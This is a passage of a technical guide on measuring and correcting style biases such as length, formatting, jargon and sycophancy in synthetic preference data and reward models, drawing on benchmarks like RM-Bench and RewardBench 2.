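A classifier can usually detect which model wrote a response, so the builder also needs to know whether style reveals the label. Testing this requires two classifiers that use only style features. A *dataset classifier* predicts whether a pair is human-labelled or synthetic. A *label classifier* predicts which response in a pair was chosen, as in the formatting test by Curci and colleagues.

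If s_A and s_B are the lists of style features for two responses in random order, a simple label classifier is

P(A was chosen) = σ(w · (s_A − s_B)).

This is Arena's style-control formula without the strengths of the models. The dataset classifier should receive the features of the chosen and rejected responses separately, since otherwise it can't detect a difference in how the labels relate to style. Comparisons within the pair, such as whether the chosen response has more headings, also help.

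The two classifiers can give opposite results, as two invented cases show. Both label classifiers below train on synthetic pairs.

| Human-labelled pairs | Synthetic pairs | Dataset classifier | Label classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response has a heading. | Every response has one heading. | 100% | 50% |
| One response per pair has a list, and people choose it 80% of the time. | One response per pair has a list, and the procedure chooses it 80% of the time. | 50% | 80% |

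The datasets in the top row are easy to tell apart, but chosen and rejected responses have the same number of headings, so headings can't help a reward model predict the label. The difference is harmless as long as the policy also uses one heading in every response. If the policy later writes some responses without headings, the reward model will have to compare them with responses that have them, and neither dataset has examples of that comparison.

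In the bottom row, the synthetic set matches the human set exactly in its use of lists, so the dataset classifier can do no better than chance. A reward model could still get 80% of the labels right by preferring lists, which a builder who used only the dataset classifier would not discover. Whether this is a fault depends on why people preferred lists, and the classifiers can't determine that.

### Estimating β with the dataset classifier

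The dataset classifier can also estimate β, the re-weighting factor from Shen and colleagues' derivation. Suppose the builder pools n_S synthetic and n_H human-labelled pairs. By Bayes' rule, the probability p that a given example is synthetic satisfies

p / (1 − p) = (n_S / n_H) × P_synthetic(example) / P_human(example) = (n_S / n_H) × β.

When the datasets are the same size, β is p / (1 − p). A predicted probability of 0.8 gives a β of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the example is four times as common in the synthetic data as in the human-labelled data. If the pool contains four synthetic pairs for every human-labelled one, the same probability gives a β of 1.

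Suppose one response in each pair has a list. People choose that response half the time, while the synthetic procedure chooses it 80% of the time. With equal dataset sizes, an ideal classifier gives pairs in which the list won a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 of being synthetic, and β is 1.6. For the other pairs, the probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286, and β is 0.4. The average β over the human-labelled pairs is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1. True values of β always average 1 over the human-labelled data, so the builder can check the estimates on held-out pairs. An average far from 1 means the predicted probabilities are unreliable, even if the classifier's accuracy is high.

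A classifier that receives only style features estimates how much more common a combination of features is in the synthetic data than in the human-labelled data. This ratio is the average of β over human-labelled examples with those features, so the classifier can't recover β for each example. That is an advantage for measuring style, because the estimate leaves out everything else that makes a particular text likely or unlikely.

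The method is unreliable when the datasets barely overlap. If a classifier separates them almost perfectly, its predictions for synthetic pairs might be 0.999 or 0.9999. Both mean "almost certainly synthetic", but they give β values of 999 and 9,999. Suppose 30% of synthetic pairs have a certain combination of features and none of 1,000 human-labelled pairs do. The human-labelled share could still be as high as about 0.3%, so β is probably at least 100, but the data don't give an upper limit. Any specific figure comes from the classifier's settings. Full-text classifiers will often have this problem because they identify models so easily, so it's safer to estimate β from a few counted features and report a lack of overlap as a finding.

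The builder should also match the prompts before training the classifier. Suppose 80% of the synthetic prompts and 20% of the human-labelled ones ask for code, and every answer to a coding prompt contains a code block. A pair with code blocks then has a 0.8 probability of being synthetic and a β of 4. This ratio is correct, but it reflects the difference in prompts and would be the same even if the two datasets answered coding prompts in exactly the same style.

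The cleanest solution is to generate synthetic pairs for the same prompts as the reference set, and to keep all pairs from one prompt together when splitting the data for training and testing. Matching prompts can also reveal real differences. When Modarres and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' responses to a prompt from the embedding of each response to it, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 83.8%, which suggests that variation between prompts had been obscuring variation between models.

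### A transfer check

Neither classifier tests whether people also prefer the style that wins in synthetic pairs. To test this, the builder can train a label classifier on synthetic pairs and test it on human-labelled ones. This check is assembled from standard methods, but it has no established thresholds and no published record of predicting how reward models fail. In a related published result, the popularity predictor of Zhang, Xiang and colleagues worked on AI answers written to specification but failed on real answers.

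Suppose the label classifier is right on 83% of held-out synthetic pairs and 55% of human-labelled pairs. Neither figure alone shows a problem. The 83% could arise because better answers really have more structure and fewer vague phrases, and people might choose them just as often. The 55% could mean that the synthetic labels hardly depend on style either, so the classifier had little to learn.

Together, the scores show that the synthetic labels follow a strong style rule that barely holds for people's choices. The rule disagrees with the label in 170 of 1,000 synthetic pairs, so a reward model that relies on it is rarely penalized during training. In human-labelled pairs, it disagrees in 450 of 1,000. If the rule is treated as a single yes-or-no cue, the calculation used earlier for length gives the favoured style a bonus of 1.59 in the synthetic data and only 0.20 in the human choices.

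| Synthetic pairs | Human-labelled pairs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | The measured features are a weak cue in the synthetic data, and people follow it about as weakly. |
| 83% | 83% | Style is a strong cue, and people's choices follow it too. |
| 83% | 55% | Style is a strong cue that people's choices barely follow. |
| 83% | 35% | People tend to choose the style that the synthetic labels penalize. |

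Errors in the human labels can also cause a fall, because they lower the score of any rule. If annotators had reversed a quarter of their labels at random, a rule that matched their real preferences 83% of the time would still score 66.5%. They would have had to reverse 42% to bring the score down to 55%, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole fall unless the labels are close to random.

The human-labelled pairs may also lack the features that the classifier learned to use. Suppose the two responses have identical features in half of the pairs, so the classifier has to guess, and it is right on 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 55%, which understates how often people follow the rule when the responses differ. The builder should therefore report how many pairs differ in the relevant features and the accuracy on those pairs alone. If almost none differ, the check can't show what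 people would choose, and the builder needs new labels.

It also helps to train another label classifier on human-labelled pairs and test it on held-out ones. If it scores about 56%, the measured features have little to do with people's choices. If it scores 70%, people have consistent style preferences that differ from those in the synthetic data.

### Where common similarity measures go wrong

Edit distance, embedding similarity and MAUVE are easier to compute than a transfer check, but each can give the wrong verdict on style.

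Edit distance, the measure in *VaPR*, treats a change in order like a change in style. Reversing the two sentences in the summary "One tablet works. Side effects are possible" takes six word edits, although the summary has only seven words and its style stays the same. Responses sampled from a single model also differ in wording. Sun and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words that equals 1 when two texts use the same words equally often. The average was 0.66 for two responses from the same chat model and 0.50 for responses from different ones. A large edit distance is therefore normal even when the generator and its style stay the same.

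Embedding similarity has the opposite problem if the embedding mainly represents content. The two summaries in the synthetic flea-treatment pair would probably get a high similarity score because both are about dogs, fleas and a tablet. Their difference in formality, which could reveal the label, would hardly affect the score.

For the same reason, a plot of embeddings from two datasets is weak evidence that their styles match. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) projected embeddings of samples from its synthetic preference data and from existing datasets, including the human-labelled HH-RLHF, onto a two-dimensional map. Its data covered nearly the whole area of the others, which the paper reasonably used to show diversity. But two datasets can cover the same area even if one is written in formal paragraphs and the other in casual fragments.

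*MAUVE* (2021) introduced a score for how closely machine-written text matches human-written text. It embeds both sets of text with a language model, groups the embeddings into clusters, and compares the share of each set that falls into each cluster. If these shares are P and Q, the method forms mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for many values of λ between 0 and 1. It then measures how far P and Q each diverge from R and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the shares are identical.

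Like pooled lengths, the MAUVE score doesn't use the preference labels. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have one plain and one formatted response. People choose the formatted response half the time, while a synthetic procedure always chooses it. Both datasets contain the same 2,000 texts, so MAUVE gives a perfect score of 1. The label classifier would get 100% on the synthetic pairs and 50% on the human-labelled ones. Comparing the two datasets' chosen responses with each other, and likewise their rejected responses, would reveal this mismatch. As with length, it could still miss a mismatch that lies only in which chosen response is paired with which rejected one.

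## Testing whether the reward model has learned the style difference

A synthetic set can fail the transfer check and still produce a sound reward model, because a model that judges quality well gains little from a style cue. The builder has to test the trained model itself to find out whether it relies on one. The usual test, accuracy on held-out pairs, is poorly suited to this.

Held-out synthetic pairs come from the same procedure as the training pairs, so they contain the same style and length cues. If the chosen response is longer in 82% of them, a reward model that only compares lengths will score 82%. On human-labelled pairs, the same model would score only 55% if people chose the longer response 55% of the time, and the drop would reveal the problem. If people also chose the longer response 82% of the time, the model would score 82% on both sets and the problem would go unnoticed.

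An easy improvement is to split the human-labelled pairs by which response is longer. Suppose the longer response won 600 of 1,000 pairs, and the reward model ranks 90% of those correctly but only 40% of the other 400. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but it does worse than chance when people preferred the shorter response. This is a warning sign that the model has learned to rely on length, but not proof, since the pairs that the shorter response won may be closer calls.

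### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual test removes that ambiguity. The builder changes one style feature of a response, keeps the content fixed, and compares the reward model's scores for the two versions.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three statements about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66. The extra phrase changed the score 19 times as much as the error did. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer false statement has a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one.

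Builders who need hundreds of such pairs will usually have a language model write them, so traces of rewriting may affect the scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem with RATE, a protocol that rewrites each answer twice. To test jargon, for example, a model first adds technical terms to an answer and then rewrites the result in plain language. The test compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original, so both versions contain traces of rewriting.

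### Five features and the human baseline

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied this test to length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They used 100 questions per feature and had GPT-4o write the responses. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork preference collection, scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair.

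For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher and 0 otherwise. Let hᵢ be 1 if the human majority prefers that version and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs, the two measures are

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ and miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|.

Skew is how often the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher, and miscalibration is how often its ranking conflicts with the human majority's. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an overall skew of more than 60% and an average miscalibration of 39.4%.

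The separate features are more informative than these averages. The reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, the largest skew of any feature, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time, close to an even split, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time, and the two conflicted in more than half of the pairs. Choosing at random at the same overall rate would have produced conflicts in about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices on jargon were no better than random.

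The target for skew is therefore the human rate, which may be far from 50%. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For vagueness, the skew was about 61%, and miscalibration again exceeded 50%. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did but still disagreed with them on 40.6% of those pairs, so reward models and people can have similar overall rates while choosing differently on individual pairs.

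GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better as judges, which matters to builders who use language models to label pairs. The three models preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The human baseline is uncertain. The published agreement rates imply that the annotators were unanimous on only 14 of the 89 length pairs with a clear majority, so changing one vote could have altered most of those verdicts. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise.

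Some pairs also differed in content. In the length example, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so a reader could prefer it for the added information or dislike it for the jargon. Before running such a test, a builder should have people check a sample of the pairs for differences in content.

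### From the training data to a repair

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response had a list or similar structure, it was the chosen response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly a difference in each feature correlated with choices on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. They infer that reward models turn small imbalances in the data into stronger preferences.

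This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it by changing the training data, and all four reward models learned from the same collection. The size of an imbalance also doesn't predict the size of the problem. Structure had a larger imbalance than jargon, but the reward models matched people well on structure and badly on jargon.

To repair the reward model, they propose training it further on counterexamples. They find training pairs in which neither response has the unwanted feature and have GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, keeping the original chosen response marked as better. Each feature needed only 500 to 1,000 of these pairs, though for structure and jargon they also added 250 ordinary pairs.

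Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. The 3-point fall for length could easily be chance. Miscalibration rose by about 4 to 5 points for structure and sycophancy, which could also be chance.

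The added pairs may have produced a mixed result because the exaggerated feature always appears in the rejected response, which teaches the reward model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. That helps with jargon, which people disliked, but not with structure, which they liked. GPT-4o also wrote both the added pairs and the test pairs, with the same rewriting instructions for most features, so some of the gain may depend on recognizing GPT-4o's way of exaggerating. Testing the repaired models on pairs from another rewriter would show how much of the gain does.

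### When newer reward models penalize length

A test that looks only for a preference for long answers can miss a preference for short ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for both on GSM8K maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B answered each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect answer for each problem. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words.

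Each reward model had to rank the correct answer above the incorrect one, first when the correct answer was concise and then when it was verbose. If verbosity has no effect, the two accuracies should be equal. The last column gives the accuracy with verbose answers after a correction.

| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
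| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, but it reached 83.7% accuracy when the correct answer was much longer. A test set with long correct answers would therefore have made it appear good at judging mathematics. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct answer became verbose. *One Bias After Another* attributes this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. If so, the newer models' penalty on long answers is an overcorrection.

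A person might also find 477 words tiresome for a simple problem, and a penalty would be reasonable if both answers were right, but here the other answer was wrong. The test is weaker because only the verbose answer is a rewrite, so traces of rewriting could have lowered its score. The paper also describes checking the concise answers for correctness, but not the expanded ones.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

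The correction in the table works inside the reward model. Before producing a score, the model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over verbose correct answers, subtract the average over concise correct answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. They then remove it:

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

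If the score is a weighted sum w · h, it changes by −(p · h)(w · p). A reward model that gives no weight to verbosity has w · p = 0, so its scores don't change. The same operation can reduce a bonus for verbosity in one model and a penalty for it in another. On a general benchmark, the length correction lowered average accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

*One Bias After Another* reports that this operation reduced biases related to length, expressed uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. For example, opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" had lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and the operation removed nearly all of that drop. The results for position were less consistent, with large improvements for DeBERTa but little change in several other cases.

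The correction did not fix sycophancy, probably because agreeing with users is useful when they are right. In multiple-choice maths, wrong suggestions from the user overturned AllenAI-Llama-8B's correct choices 75.6% of the time before the correction and 88.7% after it. Correct suggestions fixed its wrong choices 96.3% of the time before the correction and 27.6% after it.

The paper also lists sensitivity to the style of particular language models as resistant to correction, but on weaker evidence. It reports how well a linear classifier could detect model style in the reward models' internal numbers, not how their rewards changed after a correction. Removing one direction lowered the classifier's AUROC to about 0.54 in four of the five reward models, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so a linear correction for model style may be worth testing properly.

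### Rewards for a familiar model's style

To measure that sensitivity, *One Bias After Another* uses likelihood. For a language model m, let s_m be the log-probability it gives a response, divided by the response's length in bytes. The measure is

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other language models.

Subtracting the median matters because ordinary, fluent text is likely under every model. A high Δs_m means the response is especially typical of m. The researchers computed Δs_m for ten language models on 4,800 responses written by 24 models, and correlated it with the five reward models' scores.

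The correlations were weak but mostly statistically significant, with an average absolute value of 0.08 to 0.12 for each reward model. The larger ones included 0.37 between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and similarity to Qwen2.5-7B's style, and −0.23 between DeBERTa's scores and similarity to Gemma 2 9B's style.

The researchers suggest that reward models pick up these preferences from the models that wrote their training responses. This remains a hypothesis because the study did not vary the training data, and one of its results fits the hypothesis poorly. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, but one of them, DeBERTa, dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed, so its training data can't have contained that model's responses. Text that Qwen2.5-7B assigns high probability to may be better on average, or it may resemble the style of older models whose responses were in the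 data.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models themselves for *RewardBench 2*, so their evidence about training data is more direct. When reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, they placed responses from their own base model's family higher than other reward models did. Reward models trained on preference data from the Tülu project also ranked Tülu models' responses higher than reward models trained on Skywork data did. Both the base model and the preference data therefore seem to affect which models' responses a reward model favours. A builder whose synthetic pairs come mostly from one generator should check whether the reward model favours that generator's responses over equally good ones from elsewhere.

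### Style in RM-Bench

Public benchmarks can serve as the test if they separate style from correctness. RM-Bench, from October 2024, separates them using 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, maths and code. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses, right and wrong, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognizing a stronger model's writing.

For each prompt, Liu and colleagues made three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine results.

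| Correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A preference for long, formatted text helps a reward model in the easy comparisons but leads it to the wrong answer in the hard ones. The overall score averages all nine comparisons, so the gains offset much of the losses, and a reward model with a severe style bias can still get an acceptable overall score.

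In the original paper, a Skywork model had the best overall score, 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. These results are now historical, but the same three-way split works for any reward model.

Malik and colleagues unintentionally confirm that a builder can learn little about style from the average RM-Bench score. Across 17 reward models, that average had a correlation of 0.98 with scores on the original RewardBench, which does not control for style. Some of the 17 models were deliberately poor, which raises such correlations, but a builder should still look at the easy and hard scores separately.

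The hard comparisons are also more extreme than most real choices. In chat, the concise correct answer averages 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones average over 400. A reward model could fail on these comparisons but still choose correctly when one answer is only 20% longer. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarizing, so some summaries of wrong answers may have left out the error.

Liu and colleagues found that reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat produced policies that depended less on style, but they tested only four reward models. Across other tasks, RM-Bench scores correlated with policy performance at 0.55, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

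### Style in RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has no comparable style test. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues limit the influence of style mainly by drawing responses from 20 models. For prompts with a precise instruction, such as avoiding a given letter, all four answers come from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar.

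One part of the benchmark, called Ties, does test for arbitrary preferences. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between its highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. The answers are mostly short, so Ties would not reveal a preference for headings or long explanations.

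A builder comparing published scores should check whether they include the Ties part. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests language models as judges, leaves it out because it doesn't fit the paper's format.

Some wrong answers to the factuality questions contain errors that a model made on its own, and others come from models told to make subtle mistakes. The spontaneous errors were harder for reward models to detect, which supports the earlier concern about training on deliberate errors.

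Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score in the 2025 paper, 84.1%. *One Bias After Another* still describes it as the leader in 2026, with about five points separating the top five models. The same model, also called Skywork-Llama-8B, lost 7.5 points on GSM8K when the correct answer became verbose, so leading the benchmark doesn't rule out a style bias.

A high score also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and results when the reward model chose the best of 16 responses. The correlation was much weaker for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy on reward scores. The policy started at an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Training with a reward model that scored 72.9 on the benchmark but had a different base model from the policy raised this average only to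 54.5. A reward model that scored 55.6 but shared the policy's base model raised it to 60.7.

### Selecting from the policy's own responses

The last check applies best-of-N selection to the policy's responses. The builder runs it on several hundred prompts with increasing N and records the length and formatting of the selected responses. People then compare each selected response with a random one from the same policy, without knowing which is which.

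Length or formatting that keeps increasing after human ratings stop improving is a warning sign. The invented results below are for 400 prompts, using the earlier policy that writes 600 tokens on average.

| N | Average length of selected response (tokens) | With lists | People prefer it to a random response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 662 | 57% | 58% |
| 16 | 706 | 62% | 59% |
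| 64 | 741 | 66% | 57% |

Selecting from four responses instead of one helps, but increasing the number to 64 adds 79 tokens and more lists without a visible benefit. Each human percentage has a margin of error of about 5 points, which could hide a small improvement. Asking people to compare the response selected from 64 directly with the one selected from four would be a more sensitive test.

With normally distributed scores and lengths, as in the earlier West-of-N example, the selected response is longer than average by

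ρ × s × E_N,

where ρ is the correlation between score and length, s is the standard deviation of the lengths, and E_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal values. E_N is about 1.03 for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.35 for N = 64. The lengths in the table correspond to ρ = 0.4 and s = 150 tokens.

The builder has to calculate ρ separately for each prompt and then average the results. Training only compares responses to the same prompt with each other, so scores can be generally higher for one prompt than another for no meaningful reason. A correlation over all responses together mixes these differences between prompts with the effect of length.

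*One Bias After Another* shows the consequence with 64 responses to each of 512 prompts. An earlier method for correcting length bias lowered the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but slightly raised the average within prompts, from 0.10 to 0.116. Removing the verbosity direction lowered the within-prompt average to about 0.04.

The paper repeated the selection on GSM8K, where answers can be checked. Removing the length direction raised the accuracy of DeBERTa's selections from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the other four reward models' results by at most 0.2 points. These tests use correct answers and an automatic judge instead of human ratings, so they don't show whether people would notice a difference in open-ended responses.

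Training can amplify a style bias more than selection does, so the builder should repeat the check with responses from later versions of the policy.

### A verdict on two reward models

Two models from the RM-Bench results have almost exactly the same overall accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Overall | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
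| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 64.9 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 54.3 | 87.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 64.8 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 78.6 | 52.3 | 49.6 | 78.9 |

When both answers have the same style, BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR-10.7B pick the correct one at similar rates, 69.7% and 67.6%. When the correct answer is the plainer one, BTRM-Qwen2-7B picks it 34.5% of the time, compared with 69.4% for SOLAR-10.7B.

The three accuracies also give a rough measure of how much style counts relative to correctness. Assume that score differences are normally distributed with the same spread in every comparison, that being correct shifts them by c, and that having the richer style shifts them by d. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

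easy = Φ(c + d), normal = Φ(c), hard = Φ(c − d).

For BTRM-Qwen2-7B, c is about 0.52 and d about 0.86, so a richer style counts about 1.7 times as much as a correct answer. For SOLAR-10.7B, c is about 0.46 and d about −0.16, so it has a smaller bias, towards plainer answers.

For a general chat assistant, the builder should reject BTRM-Qwen2-7B, since a policy could raise its score more by adding detail and formatting than by being right. SOLAR-10.7B is good enough for the best-of-N check, where the builder should watch for answers that become too short. On maths and code, SOLAR-10.7B's accuracy is close to chance, so its resistance to style doesn't help. For those tasks, the builder should reject both models and check answers automatically where possible.

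## Correcting a mismatch without creating another

If a reward model fails these tests because of its training data, the builder can correct the data and retrain the model. Dropping pairs or changing their weights takes almost no effort. Adding human-labelled pairs, regenerating responses and building pairs of equally good responses take more effort, but they can supply comparisons that the synthetic set lacks.

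### Dropping and reweighting pairs

Suppose the longer response is the chosen one in 82% of 10,000 synthetic pairs, and the target is 55%. The longer response won 8,200 pairs and the shorter one won 1,800. To reach the target by dropping pairs, the builder keeps all 1,800 and a random sample of the others:

1,800 × 0.55/0.45 = 2,200.

This leaves 4,000 pairs.

Reweighting keeps all 10,000 pairs and multiplies the training loss of each by a weight, which is the target share divided by the current share:

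- 0.55/0.82 = 0.67 for pairs that the longer response won
- 0.45/0.18 = 2.5 for pairs that the shorter response won

The 8,200 pairs then count as 5,500 and the 1,800 as 4,500. Each weight is 1/β, where β is the re-weighting factor estimated from length alone.

Unequal weights reduce statistical precision. If all pairs are equally noisy, a weighted average over them is as precise as an unweighted average over

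(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² / (8,200 × 0.67² + 1,800 × 2.5²) ≈ 6,700 pairs.

Reweighting is therefore usually the better choice. Dropping makes sense when the builder has more pairs than needed or wants to save on training. Reweighting does magnify errors in the rarer group. If 180 of that group's 1,800 labels are wrong, they count as 450 after reweighting, and their share of the total rises from 1.8% to 4.5%.

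Both methods divide the odds that the longer response wins by 2.5/0.67 = 3.7 in every pair. This reduces the length bonus by ln 3.7 = 1.32, from 1.52 to 0.20. The correction is right if the labelling procedure gave longer responses the same extra bonus in every pair. In the earlier example, the procedure chose the longer response in 60% of the pairs where the shorter one was better. Dividing those odds by 3.7 lowers the 60% to 29%, so a reward model that learned the corrected odds would rank these pairs correctly. If the procedure favoured length only in chat, the same weights would wrongly favour short answers in maths, so the builder should calculate the weights separately for each type of prompt.

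Neither selecting nor reweighting pairs helps when style and quality coincide in every pair. If the chosen response is always both more accurate and more formal, it will be so in any subset of the pairs and under any positive weights. A reward model that detects only formality would get every label right before and after the correction. Similarly, if the longer response is chosen in all 10,000 pairs, there are no pairs favoring the shorter response to keep or give more weight.

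### Adding human-labelled pairs or regenerating the responses

Human-labelled pairs can supply the missing cases, such as a plain answer that beats a polished one, but they do little to change how often the longer response wins overall. Adding 10,000 human-labelled pairs in which the longer response won 55% of the time would only lower the overall share from 82% to 68.5%, and reaching 60% would take 44,000 such pairs.

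Adding RMBoost's synthetic pairs to real ones raised accuracy throughout Shen and colleagues' experiments, but a reward model can be accurate on average and still rely on length. If the human-labelled responses come from an older model, the reward model can distinguish them from the synthetic ones and learn a different length bonus for each. If the synthetic bonus is larger, the reward model may apply it to the current policy's responses, which look more like the synthetic ones. Mixing therefore works best when people have labelled responses similar to the policy's own.

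Regenerating the responses works better when the cue comes from how a model wrote them, as it can with contrasting prompts. The builder can ask for the same format in both responses and draw a pair of lengths, such as 120 and 100 words, from the reference set. The builder then randomly assigns the longer length to the intended better response in 55% of pairs. Someone has to recheck the labels, because an answer shortened to 100 words may lose the step that made it better. The lengths also need measuring again, since models follow length instructions only approximately.

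### Adding pairs of equal quality

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes tie training, which adds ties to the ordinary DPO data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in style, and the builder picks the "chosen" one at random. A reward model with a length bonus of 1.52 would have an average loss of 0.96 on ties between a long and a short response, compared with 0.69 without the bonus, so training on ties pushes the bonus towards zero.

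Moya and colleagues derive this effect for a policy that scores responses by a weighted sum of features, using an approximation that holds when the score differences are small. With one quality feature and one style feature, the weight on style is proportional to

(Q × s − R × q) / (Q × S − R²).

Here q and s are the average differences in quality and style between chosen and rejected responses, Q and S are the averages of the squared differences, and R is the average product of the quality and style differences. The weight on style is zero only when s/q = R/Q; otherwise the policy learns to use style. The equality holds when the labels depend on quality alone and follow the Bradley–Terry model, which is the exception described earlier for covariate shift.

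For example, let Q and S be 1, R be 0.3 and q be 0.5. If s is 0.15, style gets no weight. If s is 0.4, style gets a weight of 0.27 and quality 0.42.

The two responses in a tie don't differ in quality, and random labeling makes their average difference in style zero, so ties contribute only to S. If a quarter of the training data is ties, and their average squared difference in style is also 1, the weight on style falls to 0.20 and the weight on quality rises slightly, to 0.44. Ties with larger differences in style lower the weight on style more. If the average squared difference is five times as large in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, the same share of ties cuts the weight on style to at most 37.5% of its original value, according to Moya and colleagues' formula for a simplified case.

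Ties are less likely to overcorrect than the counterexamples of Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which the rejected response always has the unwanted feature. Their random labels equally penalize preferences for and against the feature. But ties also weaken style preferences that people have good reason to hold, so the builder should use them only where people consider the two versions equally good.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model that chose between two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant attributes such as the building's age and the size of the lobby also tended to indicate the better hotel. Each tie was a pair of hotels that were almost equally good but differed strongly in the irrelevant attributes.

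| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation suppressed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Training with ties made the model much more accurate when the irrelevant attributes stopped being informative, without making it less accurate on the original task. This model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was suppressed. If ties had only reduced its reliance on those attributes, one would expect the opposite. The test sets may differ in difficulty, or the model may have learned a slight preference in the other direction.

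Ordinary text has no known formula for quality, as the hotels do. A builder could make ties by reformatting an answer without changing its content and having people confirm that the two versions are equally good. In a discussion of the post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter points out that ties picked by a careful but imperfect judge can reduce a model's reliance on features the judge ignores, but can't correct the judge's own errors.

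Some ties help more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues first trained a model on the ordinary pairs, then selected the ties in which it most strongly preferred one response. Training on a tie has no effect if the model already rates both responses equally. With 500 ties selected this way, accuracy on hotels with reversed correlations was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, the better response usually had more emojis in the training data and fewer in the test data. Each tie paired a response with a copy that had no emojis, and selecting them raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%.

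Both experiments controlled how the ties were made. With natural text, the same rule could favour faulty ties, because a model may also strongly prefer one version when rewriting has damaged the other. People should therefore check the selected ties as well as a random sample of all candidates.

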